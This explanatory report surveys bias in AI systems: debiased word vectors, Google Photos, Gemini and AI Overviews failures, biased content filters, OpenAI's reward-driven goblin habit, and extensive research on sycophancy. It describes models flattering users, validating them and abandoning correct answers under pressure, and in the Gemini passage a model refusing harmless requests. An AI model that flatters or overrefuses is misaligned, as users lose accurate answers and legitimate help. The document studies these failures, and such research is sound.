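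*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that words still clustered by gender after debiasing had made them neutral. Suppose "nurse" is (−0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" is (−0.5, 0.7) and "electrician" is (0.6, −0.7), where the first number is the word's position along the gender direction. Setting the first number to zero makes all three words neutral by the method's definition, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "electrician" because of the second number.

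To measure this in real vectors, Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words originally most biased towards male and the 500 most biased towards female, and had an algorithm sort them into two groups. The groups matched the words' original gender bias with 99.9% accuracy before debiasing and 92.5% after. A second method, which changed how the vectors were trained, reduced the accuracy from 100% to 85.6%. A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy for the first method and 96.5% for the second.

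The researchers warned that a program for screening CVs could use these remaining patterns to favour men, but they did not test one. Some of the clustering may have little to do with gender. Nurses and receptionists both deal with the public, so the vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" should be similar even in a language without gender stereotypes.

Karvonen and Marks's editing method also removes one direction for gender and one for race in each layer. As with the word vectors, a good classifier could probably still recover some information about gender and race from the edited activity. But the hiring gaps nearly disappeared, so any information that remained had little effect on the decisions.

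### When information inside a model is evidence of bias

A model needs to represent gender or race for some legitimate tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun or recognising that a legal case involves race. The problem arises when this information affects a decision that should not depend on it.

Gemma 3 12B shows why internal tests can mislead. In the mortgage study, its approvals were equal, but steering it towards Black names produced denials. In the realistic hiring test, the same model favoured Black candidates. Anyone who had seen only the steering results would probably have predicted the opposite. The findings don't contradict each other, because lending and hiring are different decisions, but a direction that causes denials in one task is a poor guide to which group will be disadvantaged in another.

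Internal measurements can also miss a bias that is visible in the output. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) changed the stated gender of users who wanted film recommendations, and compared the change in each model's internal activity with the change in its recommendations. The two changes were only moderately related in Mistral 7B and hardly at all in Llama 8B. For many of Llama's users, the recommendations changed substantially even though the measured internal change was small.

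An audit should therefore begin by testing the system's decisions, using the instructions and kinds of documents it will receive in practice. It should include enough borderline applicants for a small preference to change the outcome. If the decisions differ between groups, internal tests can help find the cause. In the hiring study, removing the race direction closed the gap, which is good evidence that the model had been using race and gives the developer a possible remedy.

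If the decisions are equal, a difference in the model's internal activity is a reason to test more situations, especially if the developer plans to fine-tune the model or change its instructions. The difference should count as evidence of bias in itself only if adding it to the model's activity, in an amount no larger than the difference between real applicants, changes the decisions in a consistent direction, and a random addition of the same size does not. Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators require companies to show that adding demographic differences to a model's activity does not systematically change its decisions. Without a limit on the size of the addition, almost any model could fail such a test.

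Evidence about a model's internal representations matters more when other software uses those representations directly. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested models that process both images and text on workers whose gender was unclear. Some models represented a florist or a nurse as female internally but answered "male" when they had to choose. A search engine that ranks pictures by comparing their representations doesn't use the model's answers, so testing only the answers would miss the associations that determine the search results.

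Ideally, auditors could inspect a model and predict which realistic situations would make it unfair. Karvonen and Marks tried this by looking for internal features related to race and gender in models that had passed the simple hiring test. Models with more of these features seemed to develop larger gaps once the researchers added realistic details, but the sample was small. Attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

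## Google's fixes to biased outputs, and filters with biases of their own

Researchers in the hiring and mortgage studies chose their own prompts and could look inside the open models. Outsiders can examine much less when a commercial product gives an offensive answer and the company changes it within days. This happened with Google's photo app in 2015, its image generator in 2024 and its AI search answers in 2026. Each time, Google removed the most visible errors but published little about what it had changed.

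### A label that Google Photos stopped using

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a programmer in Brooklyn, found that Google's new Photos app had grouped pictures of him and a Black friend under the heading "Gorillas". According to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*, a senior Google engineer replied within about two hours and asked to examine the data in Alciné's account to find the cause. Google then stopped the app from using the label at all.

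Wired tested the app again in 2018, in an article archived by the AI Incident Database. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had removed "gorilla" from searches and image tags after the incident and was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". The block was still in place five years later, when reporters for The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) searched a collection of 44 images. The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the photos showed primates, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Baboons and orangutans were not among the four words Google confirmed in 2018, so the company may have widened the block.

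Google could have kept the block this long even if the underlying model now rarely confuses people with gorillas. Suppose users upload a billion pictures of people a day, and an improved model makes this mistake once in 100 million pictures. That would still produce about ten offensive labels a day. A company might reasonably decide that recognizing gorillas in users' photos is not worth even that many errors.

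Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the company's training collection had contained too few photos of Black people. If so, the original fault was a gap in data coverage, of the kind that the face-analysis companies narrowed within months. Google may have narrowed its gap too, but outsiders can't tell because the app withholds the label whether the model is right or wrong. Google could find out by running the model on a varied set of portraits with the block switched off.

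Blocking a label also prevents only the mistake that somebody has already noticed. *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes a 2020 test of another Google image-labelling service by the research organisation AlgorithmWatch. The service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer "gun", but not when the hand was lighter. Google apologised. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, a likely cause is that dark-skinned people appeared more often in violent scenes in the training pictures. The two Google services may use different models, so this error doesn't prove that the fault in Photos had survived. But blocking it in the same way would mean giving up the label "gun", which many customers need.

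### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, a Google correction much broader than blocking a word failed. Google had tuned its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people when users asked for pictures, presumably because image generators otherwise tend to show a narrow range. Gemini then produced pictures of Native Americans in Viking dress and of Black and Asian people as Nazi soldiers, and Google switched the feature off.

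GZERO Media's *AI doesn’t understand race or history* quotes Google's explanation that its tuning had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Google also said the model had become far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

The first part describes a correction applied where it did not fit. Suppose a generator draws white people in 90% of its pictures of doctors, and its developers make it draw them in 50% of all pictures of people. The pictures of doctors improve, but those of German soldiers in 1943 get worse, because the true share of white soldiers was closer to 90% than to 50%. A test that contained only jobs would show only the improvement. Wang and colleagues designed their test of difference awareness to catch the same problem in text.

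It is less clear where in the system Google made the correction. "Tuning" usually means further training, but people also use it loosely for instructions that a company adds to the user's request before the model sees it. Google could have deleted an added instruction, but undoing a correction in the weights would have required more training or an earlier checkpoint. *The Gemini Incident Continues* argues that the public may never learn how much of the behaviour Google intended. Later pictures do not settle the matter, because Google used a newer image model when it began to restore pictures of people in August 2024. Any improvement could come from the new model as much as from a better correction.

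### Alone with an Italian, alone with an Algerian

AI Overviews are summaries that Google's search engine generates and shows above its list of links. According to Hajdari, tests of these summaries began on 23 August 2026, when the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of her searches about an Italian and an Algerian. But the story was already out in English by 20 August, when Tangermann and Christian (2026) confirmed a Reddit user's finding in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. Google replied to complaints on X the same day.

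A search for "I'm alone with an African" returned advice to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call emergency services, while the same search about a Briton suggested making tea. The contrast in the French video was a little less stark than some reports implied. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (Saliou, 2026) quotes the answer about an Italian, which also told the user to trust her intuition if she felt unsafe, though it mentioned Italian charm first. The answer about an Algerian gave police numbers in its second sentence.

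Google agreed that the results "aren't what they should be" and said it was working on improvements. It added, in the statement quoted in Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim*, that "these inconsistent warnings aren't unique to any one group". There is some support for this claim. Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026) mentions a warning about someone from Virginia Beach, and Hajdari notes that a search about a Haitian returned a reply saying nationality makes no difference.

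Google also told Futurism, the outlet that ran the first press test, that the word "alone" had set off the warnings. That may explain why the answers mentioned the police at all, but it can't explain why they changed when only the nationality did, since every search contained "alone".

Chance could explain part of the contrast. Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search is failing kids* reports that AI Overviews gave materially different answers 43% of the time when testers repeated the same history question. If warnings appeared in 30% of answers regardless of nationality, someone who searched once for each man would have a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of seeing a warning only for the Algerian. If thousands of people tried, hundreds would get that result, and they would be the most likely to post it.

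Chance alone, though, would just as often produce warnings about Italians and charm for Algerians, and the press tests leaned mostly one way. In *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*, written for the French technology site Numerama, Imperatrice (2026) repeated the experiment with several models and origins. Outlook India's *'Call The Police'* (2026) describes a test by the German broadcaster DW that found different answers for Indians. The bias was probably real, but nobody outside Google has published enough repeated searches to show how big it was.

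### After the August fix

By 26 August, HuffPost found, the same searches instead returned requests for more context or generic answers. The answer about a Muslim, which had advised users to leave or call 911 if they felt unsafe, now described the situation as "completely normal, safe", according to Islam Channel. The new answer also mentioned the controversy over the earlier ones.

AI Overviews draw on web pages, which complicates the comparison. By then, the web had many articles about Google's racist answers to this question, so some of the improvement could have come from those articles rather than from any change Google made to the model.

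The pages could also have contributed to the original bias. In July 2026, users noticed that Google answered differently depending on whether they asked if it was acceptable to want only a white doctor or only a Black doctor. Google said the response drew on particular web pages for that search, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) reports. When AI Overviews recommended glue for pizza in 2024, the company pointed to forum jokes and to questions that few serious pages discuss. Google's *AI Overviews* calls such gaps data voids. Few reliable websites discuss being alone with an Algerian, so the search engine may have found forum posts or crime reports instead. Common Sense Media checked 2,100 links that Google cited and found that 29% led to sites where anyone can post.

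Retrieved pages probably don't explain all of this, because Saliou found a similar pattern outside Google's search engine. For the French outlet Next, she tried the statement on the standalone Gemini chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. All three favoured the Western nationalities in the test over several African ones, though to different degrees. All three also presented Roma people as dangerous. Gemini responded to the bare statement, but ChatGPT and Claude needed a direct question.

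The three companies train separate models, so a shared cause is a better explanation than one company's error. Text from the web is the obvious candidate, since all three models are trained on a lot of it and it contains plenty of hostility towards Roma people. But the companies' human raters may share some of the same prejudices, and chatbots can also search the web. Next's test can't separate these causes.

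According to one report, the problem came back. On 2 October, Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) described Google's answers about a Belarusian and an Avar, a member of a people from the Russian Caucasus. Google said the user could expect a pleasant time with the Belarusian, but advised assessing the threat and finding a crowded place if the man was an Avar. Life.ru is a tabloid with Russian state funding, so its report alone is weak evidence until someone repeats the searches. But it is what we would expect if Google had fixed its answers to the questions that caused the scandal and not to similar questions in other languages.

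### How much a narrow fix covers

A user can ask about roughly 195 nationalities. Suppose there are 20 common ways to say that one is alone with someone, and that people search in ten languages. There are then 195 × 20 × 10 = 39,000 possible searches. If a company fixes three of the phrasings in two languages for every nationality, it has covered 195 × 3 × 2 = 1,170 searches, or 3% of them. Journalists may repeat those same searches the following week and report that the company has solved the problem.

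The real number is much larger. The list leaves out religions, ethnic groups such as the Avars, and other phrasings, such as a user writing that a Somali man has sat down next to them on the night bus. A rule that matches "alone" and a nationality would miss that message. It might also intercept a harmless one from somebody who is home alone and wants an Algerian recipe. Any fix that depends on particular words, including OpenAI's instruction to a model to avoid the names of certain creatures, has both problems.

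In January 2026, Google removed AI Overviews that gave misleading normal ranges for liver tests. It removed them only for specific phrases that an investigation had flagged, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Small changes in the wording of a query can produce a very different AI Overview. The Australian research centre ADM+S collected search results for a week in January 2026 and found notably different summaries when a query suggested that the user believed in a conspiracy theory. For example, "15 minute city segregation" is about the same planning idea as "15-minute cities", but it implies an opinion of it.

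Stories are even further from the questions that Google repaired. *StereoTales* (2026), a study by the AI-security company Giskard, had 23 language models write open-ended stories in ten languages. It covers 19 character traits with 79 possible values. The study looks for bias across the whole collection of stories, because a single story about a poor immigrant proves nothing. If 60% of a model's immigrants are poor and only 20% of its other characters are, the model associates being an immigrant with being poor. The researchers analysed 1,580 associations, and 247 people in the United Kingdom rated them, with about eight ratings for each pair of attributes.

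All 23 models, including those from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, reproduced harmful associations, according to LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026). The prompts were translated by hand and adapted to each culture, but the raters all lived in one country, so people elsewhere might find other associations harmful or disagree about some of these. As evidence that such stereotypes are common across companies, the study is still better than the press tests, because it counts patterns over many stories instead of relying on one provocative question.

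### What outsiders can't infer

Google could have changed its search answers in several ways, any of which would have fixed the answer to the original question. More varied tests can narrow down the possibilities. The table shows the results expected from each fix alone.

| Possible fix | Same question in new words | Standalone Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for listed phrases | Mostly still biased | Still biased |
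| Filter for questions about groups | Fair if the filter recognises the topic | Still biased |
| Different web pages | Fair if the search finds the new pages | Still biased, unless it also searches |
| New training of a shared model | Fairer, at least for similar questions | Fairer |

The first pattern would be good evidence of a narrow rule. The other patterns are hard to tell apart, because a broad filter and a retrained model can give the same polite answers to every question a tester thinks of. A company can also make several changes at once, or update the model for unrelated reasons in the same week.

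Inferences about the model's internal representations are weaker still. The model may associate Algerians with danger even when the answer is fair, because a filter may have caught the biased output. It can also give a biased answer without having that association, by summarising a hostile web page. Telling these cases apart would require asking the same questions with the filter off, and with the same web pages supplied for every nationality. Only Google can run these tests on AI Overviews, but researchers could run both on an open model in an afternoon.

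### When the filter is biased

Companies often use a toxicity classifier as a guardrail. This is a second, usually smaller model that scores a text for insults or threats, so that the system can block texts with high scores. It learns from examples that people have labelled, so it can have a biased prediction target, as the hospital score did.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) showed how this affects African American English (AAE). In widely used collections of labelled tweets, raters had marked tweets in AAE as offensive more often than other tweets, and classifiers trained on these collections learned to do the same. One classifier wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in AAE, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white users. Some words that are insults in one community are ordinary or friendly in another, and a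 rater who sees only the text may not know which meaning applies.

When the researchers then told raters that a tweet was probably in AAE, or that its author was probably Black, the raters were less likely to call it offensive. The tweets were the same, so at least part of the difference came from the labelling procedure and not from the content. As with the ratings of job candidates, more labels from uninformed raters would not have helped.

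This fault is separate from the dialect prejudice of language models, but their effects can add up in one product. Even if a developer removed all dialect prejudice from a chatbot, a filter like this would still block a larger share of harmless messages from people who write in AAE than from people who don't.

Newer moderation services have related faults. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested one traditional service and four meant for generative AI. They found that the services were more likely to block acceptable text when it concerned an identity group. The services tended to follow stereotypes, flagging texts about disability for self-harm and texts about non-Christian religions for violence or hate. Steed and colleagues' toxicity classifier had made a similar error. These tests measured the effect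 of a text's subject, so they don't show how often current filters misjudge AAE.

### Filtering the training images of DALL-E 2

A filter can also introduce a bias earlier, when developers use it to clean the training data. *DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations* (2022) describes how OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures before training its image generator DALL-E 2. A model trained on the filtered data showed fewer women for some prompts than a model trained on the unfiltered data.

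A possible reason appeared in the captions, where filtering had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" only 6% less. OpenAI suggested that the original collection may have contained more sexualised pictures of women than of men, that the classifiers may have wrongly removed more pictures of women, or both.

OpenAI kept the filter and changed how much each remaining picture counted in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection. If *p* is the probability that this classifier gives to "unfiltered", the picture's weight is

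*w* = *p* / (1 − *p*)

Suppose the original collection has 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, and the filter leaves 860 of women and 940 of men. Women then make up 47.8% of the filtered pictures instead of 50%. In equal-sized samples from the two collections, a picture of a woman is slightly more likely to come from the unfiltered one, with *p* = 50 / (50 + 47.8) = 0.511, so its weight is about 1.05. A picture of a man gets a weight of about 0.96. With these weights, the 860 pictures of women and the 940 of men each count as 900.

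With the real data, reweighting reduced the drop in the frequency of "woman" from 14% to 1%, while "man" became 1% more frequent than in the original data. OpenAI could measure this because it had the data from before and after the filter. Outsiders didn't have such data in any of the three Google cases. However, the method can only restore the proportions of the unfiltered collection. If 90% of the chief executives in that collection were men, a perfect correction would bring the share back to 90%.

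## Goblin metaphors and sycophancy: biases that post-training creates

Outsiders could only guess what Google had changed in its search answers. In April 2026 OpenAI published a much fuller account of a bias in its own models, which had begun to mention goblins far too often. The habit was mostly harmless, and OpenAI traced it to a particular reward in post-training. Rewards can also encourage sycophancy, a more damaging tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from rewards, from the example answers in fine-tuning, and from the base model.

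### How a reward spread a verbal habit

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first clearly saw the habit in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

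The habit became more obvious a few months later with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other ChatGPT response.

The system prompt explained some of this, but the habit had also grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause. It compared answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards some answers more than others. One reward was meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the same problem. OpenAI did not report how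 large the differences were.

The company applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt. But as creature words became more common in Nerdy responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the prompt. For example, if mentions doubled from 2 to 4 per 100 Nerdy responses, they might also have doubled from 2 to 4 per 10,000 other responses. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so training that changes one can easily change the other.

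This is good evidence that the reward caused the habit, although it is correlational. A stronger test would be to repeat the training without the reward and see whether the goblin metaphors disappeared, but OpenAI reported no such test.

### Why the goblins came back

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. According to OpenAI, the reward had made goblins more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learned the habit by imitating them. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

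Suppose a model mentions a goblin in one of every 1,000 answers, and the reward doubles this to two. If the company fine-tunes the next model on these answers, that model will start at about two, and the same reward could raise it to four. Removing the reward would stop the growth but leave the new model at about two. To get back to one, the company would also have to remove the extra goblin mentions from the fine-tuning examples.

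The habit in GPT-5.5 was therefore at least partly a bias relearned from an earlier model's examples. The original reward may also have produced the habit a second time, since GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause. If GPT-5.5 started from weights that had already gone through Nerdy training, it could also have retained some of the habit. OpenAI's account does not distinguish between these possibilities.

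OpenAI used four remedies, and they acted on different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it changed | Did it address the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | The prompts available to users | No, but it removed the setting with the most goblins |
| Removing the reward | The training of later models | Yes, the original cause |
| Filtering creature words from training data | The training of later models | Yes, the reuse of old answers |
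| Telling GPT-5.5 not to mention creatures | The prompt in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | No, it only suppressed the habit |

Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but a third of them had come from responses without it. The instruction in Codex bans mentioning goblins and several other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports. The instruction appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for users who want the creatures back, which implies that the habit remains in the model's weights.

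Filtering works well for goblin metaphors because they use a few recognisable words. Other preferences are harder to filter, and *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model acting as a judge can pass on a hidden preference through its scores alone.

### An update that flattered users

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update because of a more serious bias. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy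 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem before release. The automatic tests generally had good results, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. A user trial like this is poorly suited to detecting flattery, because if people like being flattered, their approval will reinforce flattery in training and also improve the model's results in the trial.

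Late on the following Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, a guardrail that quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which had never gone through the faulty training. The rollback took about 24 hours. Because it undid all the changes at once, it could not show how much the users' ratings had contributed to the problem.

### From ratings to agreement

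In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on ratings should make a model more sycophantic. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for human-feedback training. In an idealised version, the trained model gives an answer *y* to a prompt *x* with probability

*π*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *π*₀(*y* | *x*) × *e*^(*β* *r*(*x*, *y*))

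Here *π*₀ is the probability before this training, *r* is the reward and *β* is how strongly training weights the reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). If every answer that agrees receives 1 point more than every answer that corrects the user, then with *β* = 1 the odds rise to 0.25 × *e* = 0.68, or a probability of 40%. With *β* = 2 the probability is 65%. If agreeing receives 1 point less, training with *β* = 1 reduces the probability from 20% to 8%. If the original model never agrees, the probability stays at zero because the formula multiplies the original odds, which are zero.

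The researchers then tested whether real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed had the higher average score.

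To test whether a reward that leans towards agreement affects behaviour, researchers had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward leaned towards agreement and reduced it on the others. Choosing among answers doesn't change a model's weights, so this is indirect evidence about training. But the model was also more sycophantic after reward training than before.

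The bias in the reward presumably comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. They also suspect the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. They did not test this, but it would apply to ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief, which requires a program that can reliably recognise such agreement.

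### Seven misleading cues

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, a July 2026 study, examined post-training as a whole by comparing base models with their aligned versions in five families, all with 7 to 9 billion weights. The researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. One cue was the user saying "I think the answer is C". Others were an irrelevant fact, an irrelevant argument, worked examples with wrong answers, two kinds of misleading pattern in the examples, and a false record that the model had already chosen C.

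The table shows how often each model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the suggested answer with it.

| Model family | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Qwen's base model was the only one that followed the cues often, and it did so more than its aligned version. The counts may exaggerate the contrast in the other families, because the base models may have had fewer correct answers to abandon. The study also gives rates for OLMo that account for this. The base model switched on 5.3% of the questions it had answered correctly, compared with 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Later stages changed OLMo's internal representation of the cues very little, so most of the change in this family came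 before any training on preferences.

To find out what happens inside the models, the researchers calculated a steering direction from cases where an aligned model gave in to a cue and cases where it resisted. Steering the model away from this direction restored the correct answer in 7% to 20% of the cases where the cue had misled it, compared with under 5% for a random direction. The direction therefore influences the answers, although most of the errors remained. The researchers could not repeat this test on four of the base models, which had too few switched answers to reverse, so the claim that the direction gained its influence through alignment is an inference.

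### How much sycophancy remains

The best-known recent figures come from a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026, which compared 11 models' answers to requests for personal advice with people's answers. According to Lee's summary of the press reports in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026), people said the user was in the right in 39% of cases, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often, or in 88% of cases. English-language reports gave the figure as "49% more often", which would mean 58%. Lee's reading fits the figure for the most sycophantic model, a version of Llama that took the user's side 94% of the time, 55 points more than people did.

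The same study ran experiments with 2,405 people. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise, but they trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. This makes it harder for companies to correct the bias by listening to their users.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses three tests to track sycophancy through the training of three open models, SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disputes it. The second measures how often the model agrees with the user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third covers personal advice and counts answers that validate the user, avoid giving direct guidance or accept a questionable premise. The table gives the range across the three models.

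| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | 59–78% | 51–61% | 45–64% | 43–68% |
| Shares the user's opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 82–92% | 92–94% |
| Flatters in personal advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–88% | 74–87% |

All three finished models were highly sycophantic. They are small and came out in 2024 and 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the largest commercial models of late 2026.

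Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on opinions in OLMo 3, came from a stage that rewarded answers a computer could check. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, and that developers' choice of fine-tuning data matters more.

That conclusion may understate the role of human preferences. Larger commercial models that had gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. If those models had learned to please raters, the smaller ones could have learned sycophancy by imitating them, just as GPT-5.5 learned goblin metaphors from earlier answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they could not test this because the companies do not publish how they trained the larger models. A developer could fine-tune one copy of a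 base model on answers written by people and another on a commercial model's answers to the same questions. If only the second copy became sycophantic, the habit probably came from the model that wrote the answers.

### Was the seed already in the base model?

Post-training may only bring out biases that a model learned in pretraining, as seems to be the case for many stereotypes. People often agree with each other in ordinary text, so a model that predicts text should learn that an answer someone has just suggested is likely to come up again. Reward training can also make an answer more common only if the model already gives it sometimes.

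Measurements in the July 2026 study partly support the objection. The study gave the base models the same prompts and tested whether these models' internal activity predicted which questions the aligned versions would get wrong. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. The study repeated the test without the cues to check whether some questions were simply harder. The table leaves out Qwen.

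| Cue | Aligned model | Base model | Base model, cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Average of five other cues | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

When a user suggested an answer, the base models' activity already contained a good deal of information about whether the aligned model would give in. For the other cues, it contained almost none. The study's overall estimate of a three- to fivefold increase hides this difference. It also compares unlike quantities, because the researchers subtracted the effect of question difficulty only for the base models. Measured simply as improvement over guessing, the signal grew from 0.20 to 0.33 (about 1.7 times) for suggested answers and from 0.04 to 0.23 (nearly six times) for the other cues.

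Yao, Parihar and colleagues found a stronger seed in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, and measured how far a suggestion moved a model instead of only counting changed answers. If *p* is the probability of an answer before the suggestion and *p*′ the probability after it, then

lead = log *p*(own answer) − log *p*(suggested answer)

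push = lead − [log *p*′(own answer) − log *p*′(suggested answer)]

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the suggestion's push is at least as large as the original answer's lead. Suppose a base model's original answer has a lead of 1 and a suggestion pushes the model by 1.5, so the model switches. After post-training, the lead is 6 and the same suggestion pushes the model by 3. The model now keeps its answer, although the suggestion affects it twice as much.

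Every base model moved towards the suggested answer, and further when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. The neutral sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of the professor's claim, so much of the movement was not deference to anyone. Post-training greatly increased the additional effect of attributing the suggestion to a professor or the user in three model families, but not in Llama.

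The results were different when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to a model's answer. The three base models that the researchers could test mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, even when both had been equally sure. Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, and that giving in to an objection comes from post-training.

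Their base models followed single suggestions much more readily than those in the July study. The prompts may explain the difference, because a chat format can hide a base model's response to cues, as it did in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. Yao and colleagues found the effect in chat format too, but they began the model's reply with "Answer:", which may have helped base models treat the text as a quiz. Yang and colleagues found that base models often abandoned correct answers in conversation. Their simulated users gave arguments and citations as well as simple objections, so the test also measures how easily a model believes false evidence.

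In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) offer a way to reconcile some of these findings. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages on short moral accounts, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They supplied the model's first verdict themselves, had the user disagree without giving a reason, and compared the model's response with its response to a neutral reply. In most lineages, models gave way to the user before any post-training. Post-training then changed how much they gave way on average by a median of 11 percentage points, up in some lineages and down in others.

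Models differed more in which particular questions they gave way on, even when they shared a base model. For the cookie account, disagreement raised the probability of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own chat model, although both started from the same Llama base. Across lineages, the base model's behaviour under pressure was very little help in predicting which questions would sway the finished model. That pattern was usually mostly in place by the checkpoint after preference training. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others, which could explain these results. The effects could largely cancel out in the average while still changing the answers to individual questions. Neither study tested this explanation.

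The objection is therefore strongest for a general tendency to move towards what the user says, and weaker for the other cues and for the questions on which a finished model gives in. It explains little about the goblin metaphors. The word "goblin" appears in every large language model's pretraining data, but pretraining alone can't explain why it was so much more common in one personality's responses than in the rest of ChatGPT's.

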